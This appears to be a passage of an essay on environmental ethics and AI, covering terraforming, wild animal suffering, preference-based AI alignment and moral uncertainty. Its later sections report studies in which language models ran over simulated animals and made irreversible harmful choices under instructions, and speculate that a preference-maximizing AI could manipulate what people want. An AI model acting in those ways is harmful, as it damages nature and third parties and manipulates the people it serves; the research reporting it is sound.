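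Milligan gives several reasons against mining the Moon. It matters to human cultures, it has its own history, and people who treat it as just a quarry may never be at home in space. He calls these contributory reasons, meaning that they still count even when other considerations outweigh them. They don't rule out all mining, but they do mean that a company needs to justify what it does. Milligan thinks a general human longing to explore is a poor justification, because individual people can live well without exploring anything. He thinks cheap, clean energy is a much better one, if people would use it for something important.

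In Nautilus' *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars* (2017), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that terraforming would show two vices in the people doing it. The first is insensitivity to beauty, because liquid water would transform the Martian landscape and destroy its distinctive character. Sparrow thinks somebody who saw no tragedy in losing the canyons of Mars would be missing something, just like somebody who could walk through the Grand Canyon unmoved. The second is hubris, because in his view people who have not learned to look after Earth have no business remaking a second planet as their home.

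The charge of hubris fits some enthusiasts well, but it depends on how and why people act. A patient civilization that had repaired its own planet, studied Mars for a thousand years and regretted what it was about to lose would not obviously be guilty of either vice. Sparrow may welcome this, since he doesn't oppose all settlement and says that the spirit in which people explore and settle other worlds matters. But then his argument counts against reckless terraforming without showing that Mars itself should stay as it is.

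Scientific value gives people who care only about humans a reason to leave a dead planet alone. On Earth, living things have altered the rocks and air almost everywhere, so a sterile Mars would let scientists study geology without the effects of life. Schwartz notes that people learned about runaway greenhouse warming from probes to Venus, and suggests that they would learn how to manage Earth's atmosphere by terraforming Mars. Lindquist answers that people could probably learn this through experiments on Earth, without wiping out evidence of Martian history. In later work, Schwartz has put science ahead of settlement. However, scientific value mostly supports waiting, and it weakens once researchers have learned what they can from a place.

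### Bringing dead worlds to life

Some supporters of terraforming start from the same love of nature as its critics. As Baum and Owe describe the reasoning, people who value ecosystems for their richness and diversity might do better to turn a desert into a forest than to preserve it. They compare this with arguments for terraforming by the planetary scientist Christopher McKay and others. The terraforming researcher Martyn Fogg complains that environmental ethics treats Earth as a closed system that exchanges only sunlight and heat with its surroundings. Schwartz thinks environmental ethics is limited by its focus on life rather than on Earth, since Leopold's principle would protect a Martian ecosystem as readily as one on Earth. Schwartz adds that if life is what matters, people who revere it should welcome a new place for it to flourish. Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society, belongs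 to a movement with a more human aim. The MIT Press Reader reports that advocates of terraforming see it as a crucial step towards a civilization on several planets.

Owe (2022) gives the fullest ecocentric version in *Greening the Universe*. Owe places the highest value on Earth's living system and its continuing story. The Sun is growing hotter and will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and humans are the only species able to carry that story elsewhere. On this view, refusing to expand would be an anthropocentric mistake, since it would condemn all other life for what a few generations of humans have done. Owe wants to spread whole ecosystems rather than humans alone, and to minimize the suffering in them.

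This would leave most of the universe alone. Owe describes making some planets suitable for Earth life "while leaving billions of others as they are", and suggests that people could instead build habitats from scratch, partly because that would involve less moral loss than uprooting existing planets. So Owe gives lifeless worlds some weight, but less than life from Earth whenever the two conflict.

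Baum and Owe go further and argue against preserving the whole cosmos. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would make the world better, and they say it seems clearly good to turn other planets into Earths. They allow that lifeless natural processes might have value, but they expect something better to outweigh that value across at least a large part of the cosmos.

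Rolston concedes that people may value Mars less than Earth, so preservationists can't easily reject the comparison. They can object, as Lindquist does following Cohen, that it leaves out the loss of a particular thing that was worth keeping. This helps only if the loss is large. Suppose a living planet is worth 100 points, a dead one is worth 1, and destroying the original loses a further 20. Converting the dead planet still gains 79. Preservationists who accept this kind of sum have to claim that the loss is nearly as great as the whole value of a living Earth, which is hard to believe about most planets. The alternative is to hold that some acts of destruction are wrong whatever they gain, as Katz does when he objects to domination.

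A better reply is that the value of another living world may depend on how many already exist. A person may be worth more than a tree, but it doesn't follow that the best world has people in place of all its trees. The first new Earth might save life from extinction. The millionth would add much less if value levels off, and by then some kinds of dead world might be rare. This reply supports Owe's mixture of living and lifeless planets better than it supports a ban on terraforming. It won't convince someone who thinks every additional living world adds as much value as the one before.

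The debate over Mars alone is less one-sided than this arithmetic suggests, because protecting life doesn't require terraforming the planet. In a survey for scientists and engineers, Stoner finds that the best-known arguments for terraforming Mars are significantly flawed and those against it are plausible, and concludes that people probably shouldn't do it.

### An asteroid, a canyon and a moon

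The views differ in what they imply for particular places. Few of these writers discuss all three places below, so some entries are inferences from what they say elsewhere.

| View | Ordinary asteroid | Valles Marineris | Moon that may hold microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolston | Too little integrity to protect | Protect it for its beauty and scale | Protect it as a place near the beginnings of life |
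| Lindquist | Probably replaceable | Irreplaceable | Find out first whether anything lives there |
| Sparrow | Little beauty to be insensitive to | Its destruction would be a tragedy | Native life adds a reason to hold back |
| Persson | Matters only if somebody cares about it | People value it, but others value a living Mars | Microbes have no interests, but people may value them |
| Owe | Use it if life from Earth benefits | Life from Earth comes first in a conflict | Special considerations apply |

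Hardly anyone would forbid a company to mine one ordinary asteroid. Rolston finds some value in every rock and cloud, but says it is too slight and widespread to guide action. Yet if no single asteroid is valuable enough to protect, judging them one at a time would let miners take them all. Preventing that requires a limit on the total, such as the proposal to leave seven eighths of the Solar System's resources alone.

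Valles Marineris, a canyon on Mars, is about 4,000 kilometres long and up to seven kilometres deep. Milligan thinks nobody should use it as a rubbish dump or quarry Olympus Mons for bathroom tiles. Persson suggests that people who disagree about Mars could compromise by protecting some areas and settling others. This would work if the settlers lived under domes, but not if they terraformed the planet, because the thicker atmosphere and rain would reach the protected areas too. People who wanted both to keep the canyon as it is and to create new homes for life would do better with Owe's built habitats.

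The moon is different because it may not be lifeless. Physics World's *Towering egos and careening space junk* quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that if Mars has life, it "belongs to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes". Biocentrists would agree, and ecocentrists would have an ecosystem to protect. Sentientists would owe the microbes nothing, but they would still have a strong reason to keep them, since biologists could learn things from life on another world that they can't learn from anything on Earth.

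Nearly everyone can therefore agree to search for life before converting anything, but they may not agree on when to stop searching. Marshall observed that scientists could break open a million Martian rocks and still not be sure that the planet was dead, and an ocean under kilometres of ice would be harder to search. If any remaining chance of life is enough to protect a moon, it could stay protected forever. Otherwise somebody has to decide how small a chance is acceptable, and that depends partly on what they would lose by converting another moon instead.

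## Does leaving nature alone also leave its suffering in place?

An AI that protects a forest from loggers does nothing for the deer that starve there in a hard winter. This is a problem for sentientists, who must consider how the animals in a living place fare when deciding whether it is worth keeping. If most of those animals have bad lives, leaving the place alone lets the bad lives continue.

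### Two frogs out of twenty thousand

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of how well animals' lives go, and started from how many young they have. If a population stays about the same size, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed, and the rest die before they can. A starling lays four to six eggs in a clutch, an American lobster about 8,500 at a time and an eastern oyster at least half a million. Ng thinks an animal that lives long enough to mate probably has a good life on balance, but one that starves or is killed by a predator before then probably has a bad one. If he is right, bad lives vastly outnumber good ones in many species.

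But counting lives isn't enough to work out how much suffering there is. Suppose a female bullfrog lays 10,000 eggs in each of two seasons. Two of the young survive to replace their parents, and the other 19,998 die. If one point stands for one good day in a frog's life and each survivor gets 1,000 points, the total depends on three assumptions about the young that die. The figures below are invented, and each row changes one assumption from the row above.

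| Dying young that can feel | Good days each has first | How bad each death is, in good days | Total for the brood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,998 | 0 | 1 | About −18,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | +1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | −8,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | +12,000 |

The total changes sign every time. In the last two rows, the surviving adults contribute only 2,000 points, so the result depends mainly on whether a tadpole's few weeks of life are good enough to outweigh its death.

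Biologists know too little to choose a row of the table. Sandler and Palmer's 2025 review for conservationists, *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, reports general agreement that all mammals and birds are sentient. It finds strong evidence of sentience in reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and cephalopods such as octopuses, while sentience in some insects is still disputed. But evidence about adult frogs doesn't show when a developing frog begins to feel, and many of the young die as eggs.

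Adding up the points is also a moral choice. The philosopher Oscar Horta (2015) observes that theories other than utilitarianism can judge the same facts differently. Someone who thinks no number of pleasant days for one tadpole can make up for another's agony will judge even the last row bad.

### Ng's proof and its mistake

Ng's second argument seemed to avoid these guesses. He assumed that pleasure and pain motivate animals, and that a body needs resources to produce either. Natural selection should then favour the largest difference between how success and failure feel that a given amount of resources can produce.

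Suppose n animals fail to breed for each one that succeeds. Each success uses resources C_E to produce enjoyment E, and each failure uses C_S to produce suffering S. Ng assumed that the same curve relates resources to feeling in both cases, and that each extra unit adds less feeling than the last. Making every failure hurt a little more takes n times as many resources as making every success a little more pleasant. At the best balance, therefore, nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S), where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. Ng concluded that total suffering, nS, must exceed total enjoyment, E, and called this the Buddhist Premise.

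Groff and Ng (2019) showed in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* that total suffering need not exceed total enjoyment even when failures outnumber successes. When failures are common, producing suffering uses more resources, so each failing animal should suffer less. That reduction can outweigh the larger number of sufferers. In their counterexample, feeling grows with the ¾ power of resources, which gives E = n³S, where E is enjoyment per success, S is suffering per failure, and n is the number of failures per success. With ten failures for each success, total enjoyment is a hundred times total suffering. If feeling grows with the ¼ power instead, total suffering is more than four times total enjoyment, and with the square root the two are equal.

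Ng's conclusion does hold if the square of the curve also has diminishing returns, but nobody has measured the curve. Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic curve, because human perception seems to respond to stimuli roughly logarithmically. With that curve, either enjoyment or suffering can be greater, and the balance shifts further towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

The correction therefore removed a proof that nature is bad for its animals, but it did not prove that nature is good for them. It also weakened the apparent wide agreement that suffering dominates. In a blog post, *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), Groff explains that writers often cite several sources for this claim, all of which cite Ng's original paper.

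### Mayflies and baby turtles

Some people have since concluded, more comfortingly, that evolution makes suffering milder wherever it is nearly unavoidable. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, thinks this is plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for pain that warns of an injured leg. It is much less plausible for sea turtles, because although nearly all their hatchlings die, a survivor may need its limbs for another 50 to 80 years. Natural selection shaped the turtles' sense of pain through the survivors, and it has no way to delay pain until the dangerous first weeks are over. A hatchling caught by a bird may therefore feel as much pain as an adult would.

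Animals can't get used to hunger just because it is common, since one that did would stop looking for food. Gloor adds that chronic pain from parasites or arthritis can persist because it often does little to prevent breeding, whereas an animal in permanent bliss would fail to feed itself.

These are good reasons not to expect common suffering to be mild. Gloor also claims that background states such as hunger and fear should lean negative, because a body can be wrong in more ways than it can be right. This argument is weaker. A room also has more wrong temperatures than right ones, but a working thermostat keeps it comfortable most of the time. People would have to study deer to learn how much of the day a deer spends hungry or afraid. Gloor, too, would trust close study of individual animals over any of these models, and quotes Groff as giving such arguments little weight.

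Whether wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment is therefore an open question, but it is much harder to doubt that they suffer a great deal. Even the most favorable row of the bullfrog table includes a thousand painful deaths.

### The case for stepping in

Horta is more confident in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, where he argues that most animals starve or are killed by predators soon after birth, so their suffering vastly outweighs their happiness. He also argues that anyone who cares about animals should try to reduce this suffering. Groff and Ng name him among the writers whose pessimism they think needs revising.

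Much of his practical conclusion can still hold after the revision. Doctors treat patients without working out whether human life contains more suffering than happiness. Sandler and Palmer give the example of a hiker who finds a tortoise stuck on its back. Most people would help an injured stranger in the same position, and advocates of intervention see no good reason to walk past the tortoise, which is easier to help.

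For now, advocates propose modest measures such as vaccination, contraception and help for animals in bad weather, but their long-term hopes are more ambitious. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks forward to "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just", and others have suggested genetically altering predators so that they no longer hunt.

Ng favours lower birth rates. In his example, each adult has ten young, of which three survive with a lifetime welfare of +2 each and seven die with −1 each, for a total of −1. If each adult had only five young and two survived, the total would be +1. He adds that in a standard model of competing species, lower birth rates needn't reduce the populations' eventual size. He thinks changes on this scale would require huge advances in science.

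If people fed a forest's owls synthetic meat and made its frogs lay only twenty eggs each, they would be converting the forest, even if they did it for the animals' good. An AI that cared about every feeling creature could therefore end up rebuilding the wild places that its designers expected it to leave alone.

### Would the animals be better off?

Vaccinating the deer on the town's slope might protect them from disease but cause more of them to starve later. Sandler and Palmer quote Delon and Purves, who argue that, given the nature of ecosystems, there is no reason to expect interventions to reduce suffering "rather than exacerbate" it. Advocates answer that this risk is why people should redesign whole systems. Sandler and Palmer doubt that the result would still be an ecosystem, since keeping the animals from harming one another would make it more like a large zoo.

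This is a strong objection to any ambitious intervention today. But it depends on our ignorance, and an AI that can predict what would happen to each population could remove much of it, so anyone who would still want the AI to hold back needs another reason.

If wild animals' lives are bad and nobody can improve them, then fewer wild animals would be better. Destroying habitat might then look like a simpler remedy, and the steep decline in wild vertebrates over the past fifty years would seem to be good news. Sandler and Palmer suggest that this conclusion may reduce the whole view to absurdity. The objection is much weaker if nobody knows whether the lives are bad. Groff and Ng suggest that people who care about animals should fund research and, in the meantime, judge conservation by its better-known effects on humans. Gloor argues that even a convinced pessimist has strong reasons not to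 campaign for the destruction of a rainforest, including the unpredictable side effects and the fact that nobody could undo it.

### Leaving animals to run their own lives

Another reason not to intervene is respect for wild animals' independence. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compare wild animals to sovereign communities, which outsiders may not reorganize even for the inhabitants' benefit. In *Zoopolis, intervention, and the state of nature*, Horta (2013) replies that most animals don't form such communities, and that their situation is closer to a humanitarian catastrophe or a failed state.

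He seems right about the politics, since oyster larvae don't form nations. But the worry doesn't depend on animals having states. Sandler and Palmer also report the objection that intervention is paternalistic, because people would be claiming to know better than the animals how they should live. This objection has some force for a grown wolf, which chooses where to go and what to risk, but much less for a turtle hatchling that lives for ten minutes. Most of the deaths in Ng's argument are like the hatchling's.

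Ecocentrists object that predation and death are part of what makes wild nature valuable. Predation helped produce the owl's hearing and the deer's speed. An ecocentrist can value that process without calling each painful death good, just as someone can admire a cathedral and regret the accidents that killed its builders. But the cathedral was not worth any number of deaths, and an ecocentrist still has to consider how much suffering an ecosystem is worth.

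Horta (2018), in *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics*, asks how far the two sides disagree and where they might agree. Both might support contraception for the deer, the ecocentrist because fewer deer would let the forest renew itself and the sentientist because fewer fawns would starve, but they would disagree about the owls.

### Dead moons and seeded planets

The sentientist objection to leaving a forest alone doesn't apply to a lifeless moon, because nothing there can suffer. Some sentientists would still convert the moon to support happy lives, as Bostrom's argument recommends. But those who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness could find lifeless places the easiest part of nature to leave unconverted.

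People who worry about suffering in nature have most to fear from directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other planets with microbes. Sivula (2022) sets out the case for it in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and rare in the galaxy, and if humans could destroy themselves before spreading it, then humans seem to have a duty to send microbes to other planets soon. Lasers could push small, uncrewed probes to other stars.

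Sivula argues that even people who are unsure about the value of extra life have a reason to seed other worlds with it. More life may be better, add less and less value, or make no difference, and seeding has a modest cost and no benefit only in the last case. These cases leave out the possibility that the new lives would be bad. Sivula discusses that possibility separately and considers it the more serious of two objections, because technology might prevent the other, harm to native life.

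In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg points out that some of the microbes would probably evolve over billions of years into creatures that feel pain and fear. If their suffering outweighed their happiness, it would have been better to leave the planet a "dead rock". Soryl and Sandberg lean in opposite directions on whether to seed planets with life, but in *To seed or not to seed* (2025) they agree on a temporary moratorium until people can predict the long-term outcome.

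*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* reports an argument by O'Brien (2021) that evolution favours scarcity and antagonism, which tend to bring suffering. Earth is the only place known to have animals, so there is no reason to expect animals elsewhere to have easier lives. The paper adds that natural selection may favour pain directly, because punishment often guides behaviour better than reward.

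*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that people can oppose seeding other planets with life without supporting the killing of wild animals that already exist, just as they can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. Existing animals generally try to stay alive, and killing them would wrong them in a way that never creating them would not. On this view, a sentientist can protect a forest on Earth and still oppose planting one on Mars.

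If wild animals were mostly happy, a new living world might seem good for its inhabitants. But Gloor argues that even people who believe wild animals are mostly happy would not make spreading ecosystems a priority, because there are better ways to create good lives than starting evolution and waiting. So the main support for seeding has to come from people who value life or ecosystems for their own sake. Owe, who holds this view, hopes to minimize the suffering in the new ecosystems. Sending a probe full of microbes would not allow that, because nobody would control what evolved a billion years later. Somebody would have to look after the new worlds permanently, which might make those worlds resemble Sandler and Palmer's zoo too.

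An AI might also create wild animals in a simulation. Reducing Suffering's *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* includes virtual worlds among the places where future people might put wild animals. If simulated animals could feel, an AI that modelled a forest in enough detail could reproduce the suffering of the animals in it, and a ban on seeding planets would not prevent this.

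## If an AI follows human preferences, is the value of nature already included?

Ecocentrists, sentientists and defenders of Mars would each give an AI different goals. A designer could try to avoid choosing by building an AI that serves whatever people prefer. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, an anonymous conference submission, criticizes work that considers only humans. Its example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 proposal that a machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". But many people want wild places to survive even if they will never visit them. An AI that served those people would protect the places without anyone having to settle whether a moss has intrinsic value.

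### Paying for a place nobody visits

In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), the economist John Krutilla observed that some people are glad to know part of wild North America remains, although they would be appalled to find themselves in it. Economists call the value these people place on it existence value or passive use value. Resources for the Future's *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* says this value may come from wanting future generations to enjoy a place or from a simple sense of stewardship. Unlike intrinsic value, existence value depends on how much people care, so a place that nobody cares about has no existence value.

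Spending on fishing trips and hotel rooms doesn't show how much people value a place they never visit. Economists therefore use contingent valuation, a kind of survey that describes a change and asks people what they would pay for it. The best-known case began on 24 March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003), by Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, describes the survey that the state funded to support its legal claim.

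The researchers spent 18 months writing the questionnaire and tested it in four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and spoke to 1,043 people for about 40 minutes each. They showed maps and photographs and explained that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds. They added that no Alaskan bird species was in danger of extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years.

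The interviewers then described a plan to prevent a second spill of the same kind. Two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax. The interviewers asked each respondent whether they would vote for the plan at a given price. At $10, 67% said yes, compared with about half at $30 and $60, and 34% at $120. Each person then answered the same question at a higher or lower price.

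Carson and colleagues used these answers to estimate a median of $30 per household, which they multiplied by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion. Other economists put the value of lost recreation in the Sound at about $4 million, so almost none of the measured loss came from cancelled trips.

Carson and colleagues tried to keep their estimate low by showing no pictures of oiled birds and counting "not sure" as a no. When another organization repeated the survey two years later, the results were almost identical. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on cleanup. The Coast Guard later introduced escorts much like those in the survey, and one pushed a tanker with faulty steering away from rocks about 100 feet ahead.

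This is good evidence that concern for distant places is real and that institutions can act on it. The concern wasn't universal, though. In the group that heard the lowest prices, about 30% refused to pay even $5, although some of them may have thought that the plan would fail or that the oil companies should pay for all of it.

General attitudes to nature are also favourable. In the same survey, about 56% wanted the government to set aside a large or very large amount of new land as wilderness, though only a third thought their household was likely to visit Alaska. Jeremy Bruskotter and colleagues reported in 2015 that most Americans believe nature has intrinsic value. Pam Berry and colleagues later found support for both moral and practical arguments for conservation among researchers, campaigners and officials in nine European countries. But people can agree with a survey statement without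 giving anything up. Researchers have also hardly ever asked the public whether a lifeless planet matters for its own sake, so an AI that followed stated preferences would have very little guidance about the places that hold most of unconverted nature.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta malls what they would pay to stop birds from dying in oil holding ponds. They asked each of three groups about a different number of birds.

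| Birds saved | Average stated payment | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the three averages were not statistically significant. People seem to have paid for the idea of saving birds and largely ignored how many there were.

This is a serious problem for extending such preferences to space. Suppose the amount people would pay to protect stars grew as it did in this survey, by 10% for each hundredfold increase in the number protected. Going from one star to 10^22, the low estimate for the universe, takes eleven such increases, so people would pay less than three times as much to protect every star as to protect one. If they paid a constant four cents per star instead, each person would owe 4 × 10^20 dollars. Neither answer is believable, and the survey gives no way to find a better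 one. An AI that took the first answer literally could satisfy nearly all of the human preference for wild stars by protecting a small fraction of them.

Defenders of these surveys blame the design of this one. Shoppers filled in the questionnaire by themselves, and it also described the deaths as shares of the whole bird population, from well under 1% to about 2%, which may have made all three numbers sound small. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Carson points to more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different amounts, and Carson and colleagues say that well-designed surveys do pick up such differences. In their own survey, people who expected a second spill to do more damage than the first were willing to pay more to prevent it. A panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that the method gives useful information if researchers follow strict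 guidelines. (Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Alaska paid for the main survey, and Exxon sponsored a conference volume that contains much of the criticism.)

These replies defend the method well for oil spills, but much less well for galaxies. A survey passes this kind of test if people would pay significantly more for more birds, even if they wouldn't pay close to a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many, which they often couldn't afford. At four cents a bird, 200,000 birds would cost one household $8,000, and only three of the 1,043 people in the *Exxon Valdez* survey accepted a price above 2% of their income. Because budgets are limited, the amount people would pay can't show how much they care about a galaxy. Asking them to choose between galaxies would avoid this limit, but they would still have to understand the numbers.

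Language models have a similar difficulty. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they would invest to preserve ecosystems. The same model's answers could differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether the researchers asked for a figure in billions or trillions. The researchers suspect that their questions were partly at fault, or that the models handle large numbers badly.

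### How language models answer and act

Current language models offer a rough test of the proposal, because they learn from human writing and developers then adjust them using human judgements. Concern for nature seems to have survived this process. Kunkel and colleagues gave 31 models 17 questions from a German survey of 2,552 adults. Nineteen models scored as more environmentally minded than the average German on both feelings and beliefs, and only four scored lower on both. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models, and all of them favoured living in harmony with nature.

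These answers change easily. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues put the sentence "You are a tax accountant" before the questions, the models' answers moved towards an anthropocentric view of the biosphere. Kunkel and colleagues found that three models gave greener answers when asked to act as an employee of an environmental group, and usually gave less green ones when asked to act as an economic liberal. The answers also shifted when the user claimed to hold such a role.

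AI models favour humans over animals more strongly than people do in some cases and less strongly in others. In *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), seven models nearly always chose to save one human rather than as many as 100 dogs or pigs from drowning, a stronger preference for humans than adults showed. But when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, the models had no preference between them, whereas people favoured the human. The paper also tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as a remark that goose liver is too delicious to worry about how it is made. On average, the models recognized 86% of the statements as discriminating by species but called only 34% morally wrong.

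All of these tests measure answers to questions. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive simulated tractors to harvest corn. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually used 2 units from a tank of 208. The tractors had enough fuel to finish without hitting anything. The models understood the controls, since they almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor.

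Five of the six models that reason before answering drove over the animal in fewer than 6% of encounters when the instructions counted morality towards the crew's score. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six drove over it in more than 84% of encounters. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and Brazilek and colleagues infer that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than the animals.

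Pressure from the person in charge can have a similar effect. In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) asked models to meet quotas for goods such as timber, gold and water from harmful or harmless sources. Llama-3.3-70B made no harmful choices at the four lowest levels of pressure, up to and including a threat to shut it down. At the two highest levels, starting with an instruction to ignore side effects, 70 of its 100 choices were harmful. For the newer Qwen 3.8-27B, only 11 of 300 choices were harmful across all six levels.

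In their companion paper, *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), Northen and Wang told a different model to use warm language about sustainability but base its decisions on the short-term business figure. Its average rate of irreversible, harmful choices rose from about 25% to 97%. The two papers describe deployed models differently. *Teach reality, not ethics* reports that roughly twenty of them failed most of the irreversible scenarios under high pressure, while in *Beyond the greenwash* the best of 21 models had almost no failures, too few for the test to distinguish a lasting disposition from a superficial one.

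Northen and Wang don't test forest sales, and HarvestBench is a game, so neither shows what a model would do with a real forest. But the pattern matters for the proposal because "human preferences" could mean what the public wants or what the person giving instructions wants, and these models often followed the second. Millions of people might each pay $30 to protect a place they will never see, but they aren't part of the conversation when somebody tells the AI to clear it.

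### A preference lasts only as long as somebody holds it

Even an AI that tracked everyone's preferences perfectly would protect the old forest above the town only as long as enough people cared about it. If the townspeople's grandchildren grew up with excellent simulated forests and lost interest in the real one, the AI would no longer have a reason to protect it, although nothing in the forest had changed. An ecocentrist would say that the grandchildren were overlooking something valuable, but on the preference view the forest has no value beyond what people's preferences give it. The last man is the extreme case, since the only preferences left are his.

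A supporter of the proposal can accept this and ask why people should be bound by values they no longer hold. The question is fair when people change their minds for themselves, but a capable AI could also influence what they want. If it aims to satisfy as many preferences as possible, persuading people not to miss the forest may be easier than keeping it. Designers could prevent this by having the AI always follow the preferences people have today, but that would also lock in people's current lack of interest in most moons.

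The AI must also account for what people want, as well as how satisfied they feel. Krutilla's city-dweller enjoys knowing that the wilderness is there, and wants it to exist. Convincing fake footage would produce the same enjoyment after the wilderness had gone, so an AI that measured only satisfaction would have no reason to prefer the real place. To respect the city-dweller's preference, it would also have to count whether the wilderness still existed.

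*AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* argues that humans depend on the biosphere as organs depend on a body. Harming the biosphere therefore harms humans, so an AI that must not harm humans must not harm the biosphere either. This argument could protect nature even when nobody values it, but like other appeals to nature's usefulness, it does little for the pupfish. It also doesn't apply to the Moon, because the paper defines the biosphere as all life on Earth.

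### Whose preferences count?

Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* argues that society has no single ethical view for an AI to discover. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, because it would need some of the answers before it could work out what society wants.

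The *Exxon Valdez* survey shows how much the result depends on whose preferences are counted and how they are measured. Carson and colleagues counted only the preferences of English-speaking households in the United States, which excluded all other people, as well as birds. They measured what people would pay to prevent a spill. Since the public already owned the resources, they thought it would be more appropriate to ask how much compensation people would need to accept one. That question would have produced a higher figure, but respondents tend to find it implausible.

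The total also depended heavily on how the same answers were combined. Using the median gave $2.8 billion, while a cautious estimate of the mean gave $4.9 billion and another estimate of the mean gave $7.2 billion. Adding up dollars also gives more weight to the rich, who were willing to pay more.

Designers could try to count the preferences of nonhumans too. An owl can't answer a questionnaire, but its behaviour shows that it wants food and avoids injury. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* cites earlier work that treats extracting animals' values as a challenge for AI alignment. Even if researchers managed it, the deer and the wolf would want opposite things. Mosses and moons want nothing, so no method of measuring preferences could include them directly. If people appointed somebody to speak for a moon, the AI would be following that person's judgement. Widening the group whose preferences matter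 therefore brings an AI closer to sentientism without addressing the concerns of biocentrists and ecocentrists. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests weighing human prosperity explicitly against the flourishing of animals and the conservation of ecosystems, which means giving up the idea that human preferences already settle the matter.

### What people would want on reflection

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. This could correct some faults in ordinary preferences. People who had thought carefully would notice that 200,000 birds is a hundred times as many as 2,000, and people who had learned about Io might care what happened to it.

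Yudkowsky still starts from humanity. Animals, forests and planets matter to the AI only if the people it imagines would want them to. That might satisfy Callicott, who thinks that value comes from valuers. But anyone who thinks a forest matters whatever people want has no guarantee that the AI would value it, because careful reflection could lead people to Bostrom's view of the stars as easily as to Rolston's. Moore, for example, first thought that a beautiful world had value even if no one ever saw it, but nearly forty years later he had come close to Sidgwick's view that such a world would be worthless.

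Reflection might also leave people divided. Since the AI is supposed to act only where their wishes agree, it would then have no mandate either to convert the stars or to stop others from converting them.

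## How should an agent that is unsure which view is right weigh them?

An AI could treat people's disagreement over the stars as a reason for doubt and give each view a credence, or probability of being correct. This kind of doubt, called moral uncertainty, would remain even if the agent knew every relevant fact. Bykvist (2013), in *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism*, describes a popular way to handle uncertainty about facts, such as the outcome of global warming. The agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest average. It is less obvious that this works when the uncertainty is about what has value.

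An example will show how much depends on the method. An agent must choose the share p of the accessible universe to preserve, and it will convert the rest. It has a credence of 0.8 in a conversion view, on which the outcome is worth 1 − p, so each star converted adds the same amount. Its remaining credence of 0.2 is in a preservation view, on which the outcome is worth √p, so the first reserves add the most value. Preserving 1% achieves a tenth of the possible value on this view, and preserving a quarter achieves half.

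### Following the likeliest view

The simplest method is to act on whichever view has the highest credence. The agent then converts everything, so p = 0. It doesn't need to compare how much a star matters on one view with how much it matters on the other.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that the result depends on how the agent counts the views. Suppose the agent notices that its conversion view is really five views, which differ on some fine point about welfare but all recommend converting everything. Each of the five has a credence of 0.16, so the preservation view, at 0.2, is now the most likely. Under this method the agent should then preserve everything, although it is as confident as before that conversion is right. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of the method, answer that two views count as one if the agent is certain it will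 never face a choice on which they differ. But few views pass that test, so the agent would act on a favourite view in which it has very little credence.

The agent could instead choose the option most likely to be right. All five versions favour conversion, so p = 0 again, and splitting the view makes no difference. But this method ignores how much is at stake. With a credence of 0.51 in the conversion view, the agent would convert everything even if the choice were trivial on that view and conversion were a catastrophe on the other.

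### Weighing value by credence

When values are comparable across views, MacAskill and colleagues recommend multiplying an option's value on each view by the agent's credence in that view, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. In the example, the total is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2√p.

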